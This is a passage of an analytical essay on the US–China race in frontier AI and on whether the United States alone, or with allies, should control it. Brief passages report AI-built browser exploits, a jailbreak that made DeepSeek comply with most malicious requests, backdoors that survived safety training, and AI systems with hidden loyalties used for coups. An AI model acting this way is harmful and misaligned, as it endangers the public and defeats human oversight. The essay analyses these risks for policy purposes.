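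Even China's ambitious targets would not close the gap in compute. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second.) An H100 does about a thousandth of an exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the ministry's target is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals nearly 10 million H100s. Nvidia's 6 million chips for 2026 equal about 15 million H100s, at the 2.5 H100s each that Cottier and Bye assign to its current generation. On these rough figures, China would have less compute in 2030 than Nvidia sold in 2026. Hart also mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia. At about half an H100 each, they would equal about 80,000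 H100s, roughly the same compute as Horinger.

Even with a small share of compute, China can still do large training runs. Horinger has about 40 times the capacity of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, although frontier models now need far more compute than V3 did.

### The measured lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

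The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that has passed since. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so a single measurement depends a good deal on its date. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months before on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. On its general index, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months between January and May. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used the UK government's AI Security Institute's own cyber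 tests, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, lagged less in cyber than in general ability. Its cyber ability matched an American model of February 2026, and its general ability matched one of December 2025.

The measured gap depends as much on the test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private results deserve more weight because a developer can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because its questions have leaked into the training data. On another of Artificial Analysis's indexes, however, the lead almost disappears. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*,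 noted in October that the model scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

### Models outside the measurements

Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. American companies have models that the public can't use. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The American frontier is therefore ahead of the public one, by an amount outsiders don't know.

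Chinese companies also hold models back, and Anthropic observes that they seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best work proprietary. A comparison limited to open weights would then overstate how far behind China is. The two omissions bias the comparison in opposite directions, and public data can't show which effect is larger. Wang's estimate of six to nine months, which compares the laboratories themselves, is longer than most estimates based on open weights.

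Benchmarks also measure how good a model is, not how many copies its owner can run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American models on benchmarks. But Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it on 17 July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed the company's computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

### How Chinese developers stay close

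Smuggling brings restricted chips into China itself. In the largest known case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If the allegations are true and each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, the total would be 50,000 chips, enough for a cluster on the scale of Horinger. That is also about as much as Nvidia sold to China legally in the third quarter of 2026.

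In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. The first two ratios imply that smuggled chips would supply about two-thirds of China's new compute (1 − 10/31 ≈ 0.68). The projections date from 2025, before the H200 approvals and the recent rules, but they suggest that enforcement and licensing matter more than anything Huawei is likely to do in the next few years.

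Remote access may be as large a channel. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire 2026 output is between 0.75 and 1.1 million, depending on the mix of chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-east Asian data centres. The 2027 forecast predates the American rule of 16 November, which is meant to close this channel.

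Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect their outputs. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares companies the work of building their own data, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described it as a "back door". Anthropic isn't neutral, because it sells the models in question and wants the government to act, but OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many months distillation saves.

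Better training methods help everyone, especially followers, because they make it easier to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Alexander says most advances spread quickly between the United States and China, and he sees no sign that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently than American ones. Anthropic adds that discovering new methods also takes compute, since researchers have to run experiments. If AI systems take over more of that research, efficiency gains could start to favour the country with more chips.

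Open-weight release gives everyone else what the Chinese developer has, including people in countries with few chips, though it doesn't move the developer any nearer to the frontier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers tested what people could do with such a model. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies issued a warning about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such abilities from malicious users.

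### The dispute over what the lead rests on

Alexander attributes the American lead mostly to chips. He estimates a tenfold advantage, equates that with one to two years, and says Chinese laboratories have relied mainly on American chips that they stockpiled or smuggled. Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, mostly accepts the figures and calls chip embargoes "probably good, even though it helps Huawei", but he disagrees about what follows from the figures.

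Alexander believes that China is content to trail by a year or two and win on applications such as robots and drones. Krishnan thinks that is too convenient. He notes that DeepSeek's founder believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese Communist Party has a record of redirecting huge amounts of capital once it sees an opportunity. If he is right, today's compute ratio is a poor guide to the ratio in five years. They also disagree about how easily the United States could waste its advantage. Alexander estimates that safety rules add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would cut a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold. Krishnan replies that compliance slows a whole organisation more than its cost suggests, and that the delay could matter in a close race.

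Krishnan says that industrial espionage and stolen weights definitely don't seem to be driving Chinese progress. Krishnan and Anthropic could both be right, because a company that distils a model collects its answers through accounts and doesn't steal its weights. Nobody has published a convincing breakdown of how much each channel affects the lead. Smuggled and rented chips can at least be counted, and rough estimates suggest that both channels are large. The evidence that distillation matters as much is mainly testimony.

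### Turning compute into months

A simple calculation shows how surprising the small lead is. Suppose that the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* each year in both countries, and that one country has *R* times as much as the other. The country behind reaches the leader's present level after *T* years, where *g*ᵀ = *R*. Taking logarithms,

*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If growth is fourfold a year, the elevenfold advantage that Anthropic cites equals ln 11 / ln 4 = 2.40 / 1.39 ≈ 1.73 years of growth, or about 21 months. If growth is fivefold, it equals about 18 months. Alexander's estimate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage fits the same formula.

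A common estimate is that the compute used in training runs grew four to five times a year until about 2024. More recent data on chips suggest slower growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. That figure includes chips that serve customers, so it doesn't measure training compute directly, but training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. Slower growth makes a given advantage last longer, because the follower needs more time to multiply its compute by *R*.

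| Compute advantage (*R*) | Lead if *g* = 2.5 | Lead if *g* = 4 | Lead if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (advanced chips on open sale) | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 7 (roughly the present) | 25 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 11 (tighter controls) | 31 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 31 (no smuggling) | 45 months | 30 months | 26 months |

The measured lead of three to seven months is much shorter than the formula gives for the present ratio. With *g* between 4 and 5, a lead of that length corresponds to a compute advantage of only about 1.4 to 2.6 times.

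Part of the discrepancy comes from using national totals. No American company trains a model on all the country's chips, because several rivals share them and use much of the capacity to answer customers' questions. If five American companies split an elevenfold advantage equally while China put all its compute into one project, the American advantage in any single training run would be 2.2 times, and the lead would be six or seven months. China does not pool its compute like this today, but Parrack lists the possibility among the objections to relying on the American advantage.

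The formula also assumes that the follower needs as much compute as the leader did to reach a given level. If better methods cut that requirement by a factor of three each year, and both countries learn them, the follower's effective growth is 3*g*. An elevenfold advantage then lasts 11 or 12 months. Distillation would shorten that time further. Rented chips also give China compute that its national total doesn't include.

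If the new restrictions hold, the lead could lengthen in 2027 and 2028, because the models of 2026 came from chips that companies obtained when smuggling and rental were easier. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, suggests nine. The months in the table are best read as an upper range for what strict controls might achieve, assuming the rival gets little help from the leader's discoveries.

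### What is left of sole control

If the American government had permanently kept its June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in force, it would have delayed foreign access to comparable models by about five months. By 4 November anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks that the institute built to test hacking ability. On 1 December Amazon, an American company, published the weights of Ergo, a model that matched or nearly matched Fable 5.

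Sole control of frontier AI can mean, at most, that one government is the only one with the newest abilities for some months, and it has to regain that lead with every generation of models. The lead may be worth having, since five months is enough to repair much of the software that a new model can break into, for instance. It is probably too short for learning to control very capable systems.

The United States does have something closer to sole control of scale. No other country can run as many copies of a strong model or as many experiments, and Chinese chip production won't change that before 2030. Parrack argues that this advantage will matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because extra chips will then work like extra researchers. If so, a lead of a few months could grow to years, and the measurements from 2026 would be a poor guide to the later gap. Those measurements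 don't show such growth so far. AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had stayed roughly the same since July, and Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

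## The case for control by the United States alone

People who want the United States alone to control frontier AI mostly have in mind systems more powerful than anything on sale in late 2026. The best-known argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he then founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. He therefore has a financial stake in some of his forecasts.

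*Summary of Situational Awareness* reports that Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027. He expected such systems to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would follow about a year later. He wants the data centres behind these systems to be under American control rather than in, for example, a Gulf monarchy. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he would also protect the laboratories as strictly as the B-21 bomber, and he expects the state to absorb them into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He gives allies a part in this project, but under American leadership.

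President Trump used similar language in his preface to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan itself is less exclusive. Its official web page, *AI Action Plan*, proposes exporting American AI to allies and turning the American lead into "an enduring global alliance". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the approach as promoting American technology abroad more than restricting it. Under this policy, foreigners could use American AI, but Americans would still own it and decide who gets it.

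The case for sole control rests on four premises:

1. The state with the most powerful AI will have a decisive military advantage.
2. A single holder avoids the dangers of a close race.
3. A long lead gives the leader time for safety work.
4. The United States is an acceptable holder.

The first three claims describe how much power whoever controls frontier AI would have and how few others could check it, so the more firmly someone believes them, the more it matters whether the fourth is true.

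### Whether AI decides military power

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but an American-led coalition with guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better sensors beat it in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence might compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of a year or two in AI could have the same effect. He calls this advantage decisive both economically and militarily in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China.

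The comparison leaves out how long it takes to make weapons. The coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A superintelligent system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but producing a million of them would still require metals, factories and test ranges. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, leads in batteries and industrial robots, and is on course for about 45% of global manufacturing by 2030. AI could eventually speed up factory building too, but a rival would have time to catch up or interfere in the meantime.

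A short lead should matter most in cyberattack, because software needs no factories. Even there, James Lewis of CEPA thinks the American advantage comes from the skill of the forces that use the tools, and he counts at least four other countries at or near the American level. The premise may well be true of a superintelligence that one state had for years, but it is much less plausible for a model that a rival can match within months.

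### One country, several racers

In a close race, each side is tempted to skip tests that would make it lose the lead. A sole holder would not have that problem, but the United States has several developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others would still compete for the same customers if China were shut out. Ending that competition would take a single American project, something like the national project that Aschenbrenner expects. This would be a much bigger change than tighter export rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how a government could run such a project and proposes seven safety features for it.

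Whoever controls frontier AI also has to keep its secrets. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would require, found that laboratory security was far too weak to stop a determined foreign state. It treats insiders as a serious part of the problem because a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals.

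Excluding those researchers would deprive the United States of some of the people who produce its lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They overstate the effect of a ban on foreign nationals when they conclude that it would exclude most of the laboratories' engineers, because many people born abroad are now American citizens or permanent residents, whom such bans usually exempt. Still, a project that admitted only citizens would start with fewer of the best people than the companies have now.

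### Whether a lead buys time

A lead appeals to people worried about losing control of AI because the leader can stop without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner reasons that a project two years ahead could pause for some months if its systems began to behave strangely, while the people running a project only two months ahead would feel they had to continue. Amodei makes a similar argument for a lead shared by democracies.

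But a country can safely use only the part of its lead that it is sure of. If American officials think they are six months ahead, but the true figure could be anywhere from three to nine, they can pause for only three months if they must not be overtaken. Chinese companies hold some models back, which makes the lead uncertain, and the measured lead of three to seven months leaves little room for error. Better intelligence about Chinese projects would let the United States safely pause for longer, even if its lead stayed the same.

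The leader must also want to pause. A government that seeks unchallenged dominance has no obvious point at which its lead is long enough to pause, because any pause reduces its dominance. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner gives too little consideration to a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. He would answer that an agreed pause is unstable, an argument that matters more for the theory of racing discussed below. But on his own premises, the safety benefit depends on a future American government choosing caution when its advantage is greatest.

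### The order of 12 June 2026

Aschenbrenner trusts the United States with this power partly because "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach). The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was an early test of how those checks work when the government restricts a frontier model.

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defence. At 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, the company received the order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter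 gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls to do it.

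The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, one of its investors, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already download. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the opposing account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

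Officials also had reasons to be hostile to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February, and Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" (Fortune, 2026). When the order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Hostility to Anthropic doesn't explain that request, though it may explain why Anthropic got a binding order and OpenAI a request.

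### The law behind the order

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a particular company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

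Commerce based the order partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Commerce also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

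The harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague the weights of a controlled model has plausibly released technology, but a customer who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights, design or code. The Bureau has held that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

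The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The essay argues that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority at least plausible on its face, and suggests that the government might treat particular dangerous answers as controlled technology. But he doubts that this would justify a ban on all foreign use, and notes that in January the House of Representatives had felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export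 law to remote access.

No published standard explains what made Fable 5 too dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards the government might have applied. Under the narrower one, which Anthropic's defence assumes, it could restrict a model only if the model lets an enemy do something that other available tools don't. Under the broader one, it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability already is. Hoefer sees a serious case for the broader standard, because a government that waits for proof may act only after the ability has spread irreversibly. But he warns that agencies may gradually adopt it because it is easier to administer, since officials need not know what every other model in the world can do. A government with sole control could use the broader standard to justify withholding almost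 any frontier model from almost anyone.

### How the order ended, and what it showed allies

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and computing power for testing them.

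Supporters of American control can find reassurance in this episode. Within two weeks, Bloomberg had published the secret letter, a legal technology company had sued, and Anthropic had publicly contradicted the government and stayed in business. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to Beijing. But the order ended through private negotiation, and the department that imposed it also decided when to lift it. Neither Congress nor a court restricted the department from issuing another such order. American checks made the order harder to maintain but didn't prevent it, and foreigners depended on those checks without having a vote in the United States.

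The G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France the following week. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported that allies arrived unsettled. French President Emmanuel Macron called the measure "strictly nationalist" and sought an alternative, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026). In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option." In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, wanted European states to prioritize reducing their digital dependence.

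Europe lost little in those 18 days. AI Frontiers points out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still on sale and that most businesses didn't need the very best model. Some governments were also planning for more independence before the order, including the European Union, which had launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative earlier in June. But suppliers saw an opportunity. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised borderless access, and a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This is a problem for the case for a single holder, because each time the holder denies access, it gives other countries a reason to pay for alternatives, even inferior ones, and the number of holders tends to rise.

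### Seizing power at home

If a national project did give one government a decisive advantage over other states, the people who ran it might have the same advantage over their own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed within days. Advanced AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal now stops such attempts.

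They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff who might object to an illegal order with AI systems that obey that one person. Or a few insiders could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that look obedient to everyone else. If the military bought those systems, or if the systems helped design the next generation, the loyalties could spread through institutions that had never agreed to them. The technical concern has some experimental support. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained hidden behaviours into language models and found that standard safety training failed to remove them.

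A small group might also have better AI than anyone else in the country. It could use thousands of copies to plan strategy, find weaknesses in military networks or design weapons, while the courts, the press and the opposition worked with older models or none. A single secret national project would best stop American companies from racing, but it is also the arrangement most exposed to a coup. It removes the rival companies whose models could be used to expose or resist one, and its secrecy keeps out journalists and most of Congress as well as foreign spies.

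Defenders of American control can reply that *AI-Enabled Coups* is about how to organise an AI project, and doesn't require other countries to have frontier AI. Its recommendations include training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest AI capabilities. The United States could adopt all of these and still exclude China. It could also keep several competing companies, though it would then have to accept some racing between them.

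Sharing frontier AI with ten states would create ten places where someone could attempt a coup, and more holders probably mean more attempts. But if somebody seized power in one of several countries with similar AI, the others could still resist, impose sanctions or shelter opponents. Nobody outside could do much about a coup in the only country with a decisive military advantage, and the result might last for a very long time. A sole holder therefore needs much stronger safeguards against a coup than one holder among several. The letter of June 2026, which one department sent in private under a strained reading of the law, is a poor model for those safeguards.

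The most common reply is that a Chinese lead would be worse. The Chinese Communist Party already controls the courts, the army and the press, so its leaders could use AI against the population without a coup. That is a good reason to prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one, but it doesn't justify weaker safeguards in the United States. Strong safeguards would reduce the American lead only slightly, and without them the United States might win the race but cease to be a democracy.

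### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume, as Aschenbrenner does, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. They argue that these assumptions, which are meant to show why the United States must race, also make the race likely to fail, for three reasons.

- **War.** If Chinese leaders believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they have every reason to stop it before it is finished, by sabotage or even by force. The closer the United States comes to winning, the stronger that reason gets.
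- **Loss of control.** Both sides would cut short the work needed to keep their systems under control, and a superintelligence that nobody controls doesn't serve the country that built it.
- **The end of liberal democracy.** An advantage great enough to subdue a rival power would be great enough to subdue the voters, for the reasons that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes.

The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which the United States began largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued.

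Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In this kind of game, each player does best if both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to. The more familiar prisoner's dilemma is harsher, because there each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Some invented values for the United States show the difference:

| | China holds back | China races |
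|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 6 | 3 |

Winning alone is worth only 6 here because the winner still risks war, a system out of control, or a seizure of power. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Holding back is better if

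10*p* > 3 + 3*p*, which means *p* > 3/7, or about 43%.

If winning alone is instead fairly safe and worth 12, racing is worth 3 + 9*p*, which exceeds the 10*p* from restraint at any level of trust. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how dangerous victory would be for the victor. Aschenbrenner thinks American institutions and a good lead would make the danger tolerable, but Katzke and Futerman disagree.

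The reply that a Chinese victory would be worse lowers the value of holding back while China races. If that value were −10 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 76% confident of Chinese restraint before holding back. The value of a two-sided race should also fall, since the United States might lose it. If it fell from 3 to 0, the required confidence would be about 71%. On these assumptions, fear of China is a reason to demand much better evidence before holding back, but not a reason to race whatever the evidence.

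Aschenbrenner's most serious answer is that such evidence would never be good enough. When the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, a little cheating changed nothing. If AI can improve itself quickly, a country that broke an agreement might be decisively ahead within months, before the others could respond. He would rather the United States build an overwhelming lead first and then offer China a deal that respects its sovereignty and gives it a share of the benefits. But Chinese leaders can foresee that plan. To accept the deal, they would have to trust a far stronger country to keep its word, and their best time to interfere would be before the lead became overwhelming.

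Supporters of American control could also drop the assumption that AI will give its holder a decisive advantage. If the advantage is large but not decisive, China has less reason to attack and the winner has less power to abuse, but there is also less need for a single holder. Alternatively, Chinese leaders may not believe the advantage would be decisive. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after the United States had approved exports, and argue that a country racing all-out wouldn't refuse the better chip. Chinese officials may have been thinking of a longer race, in which dependence on Nvidia would be a weakness. But if they aren't yet racing for superintelligence, an openly declared American bid for sole control is one of the more likely things to persuade them to start.

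## The case for control by the United States and its allies

Many people who wouldn't trust the United States alone to control frontier AI would trust a group of democracies. The group would include the countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them, and its members could object if another member misused AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has helped popularise the idea.

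### From an entente to a coalition

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a name taken from the title of a then-forthcoming RAND paper. Democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, developing it quickly, and keeping chips and equipment from adversaries. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes this core of the plan in his critique, *The Hopium Wars*. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and offer supporting countries a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. Amodei hoped that even adversaries would eventually prefer that offer to competing.

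Anthropic's May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, is mostly about staying ahead of China. In its good scenario, Washington has blocked smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad scenario, Washington has blocked none of these. Chinese models are a few months behind, Beijing has spread them through its army and economy, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI to much of the world. Anthropic writes of "democracies" throughout, but in the good scenario every leading laboratory is American, while allies supply machines and chips and buy the resulting AI.

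*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published the following month, gives allies a larger part. Member countries would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would make their safety rules compatible, so that companies wouldn't face conflicting tests in each country, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons. They would also defend one another and jointly produce enough cyberdefences, drones and secure computing power to do so. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, such as, in the United States, a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

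The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying out less so, until ideally the whole world has joined. Anthropic describes a similar cycle in which the coalition and its lead in AI strengthen each other. That cycle can reverse if China offers outsiders a cheaper model that is only a few months behind the coalition's, because they then lose little by staying out and the coalition has less to offer the next applicant.

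### What a long lead is for

Anthropic gives two reasons for wanting such a long lead. It thinks a close race would tempt companies to skip tests and make governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects Beijing to cooperate more readily on AI safety if the United States is far ahead, presumably because China would then have more to gain from a deal and less hope of winning without one.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That is a large difference in protection against misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about which country would keep control of a very capable system, because refusing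 a criminal's request is a different problem from controlling a system with aims of its own.

The coalition could use its lead to pause for safety research or to bargain with Beijing, but a pause would weaken its bargaining position. If it were 18 months ahead and stopped for a year to study a model that behaved strangely, it would resume with a six-month lead and much less leverage. An agreement for both sides to slow down would remove this conflict, but the coalition would have to reach it before using its lead for a pause of its own.

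### Allies that follow and allies that vote

In a coalition led by the United States, Washington could write the rules and its allies could apply them in return for chips, or the allies could vote on the rules and sometimes block what Washington wants. Allies without votes can use frontier AI and help deny it to others, but they have no say in what developers train or who gets access.

Amodei's coalition has no voting rule. It would rest on coordination among sovereign states, each with full authority over its own affairs, so it could not give orders to the Dutch government or to the US government. As long as the leading laboratories are American, US authority would cover nearly every important decision about frontier models, and a coalition of this kind would therefore not have prevented the order of June 2026.

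### How Intelsat divided the votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of an earlier strategic technology, communications satellites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.) In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. It preferred a shared one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly because other countries would have to build or permit the ground stations. In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to pursue the project. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

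Each member had votes in proportion to its investment, and the negotiators had set the investment shares by estimating telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61.0% (Forethought puts it at 60.1%). Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75%, Italy 2.2%, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0% each. Ten smaller members shared the remaining 5.7%.

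| Decision | Votes needed | What allies needed to block it |
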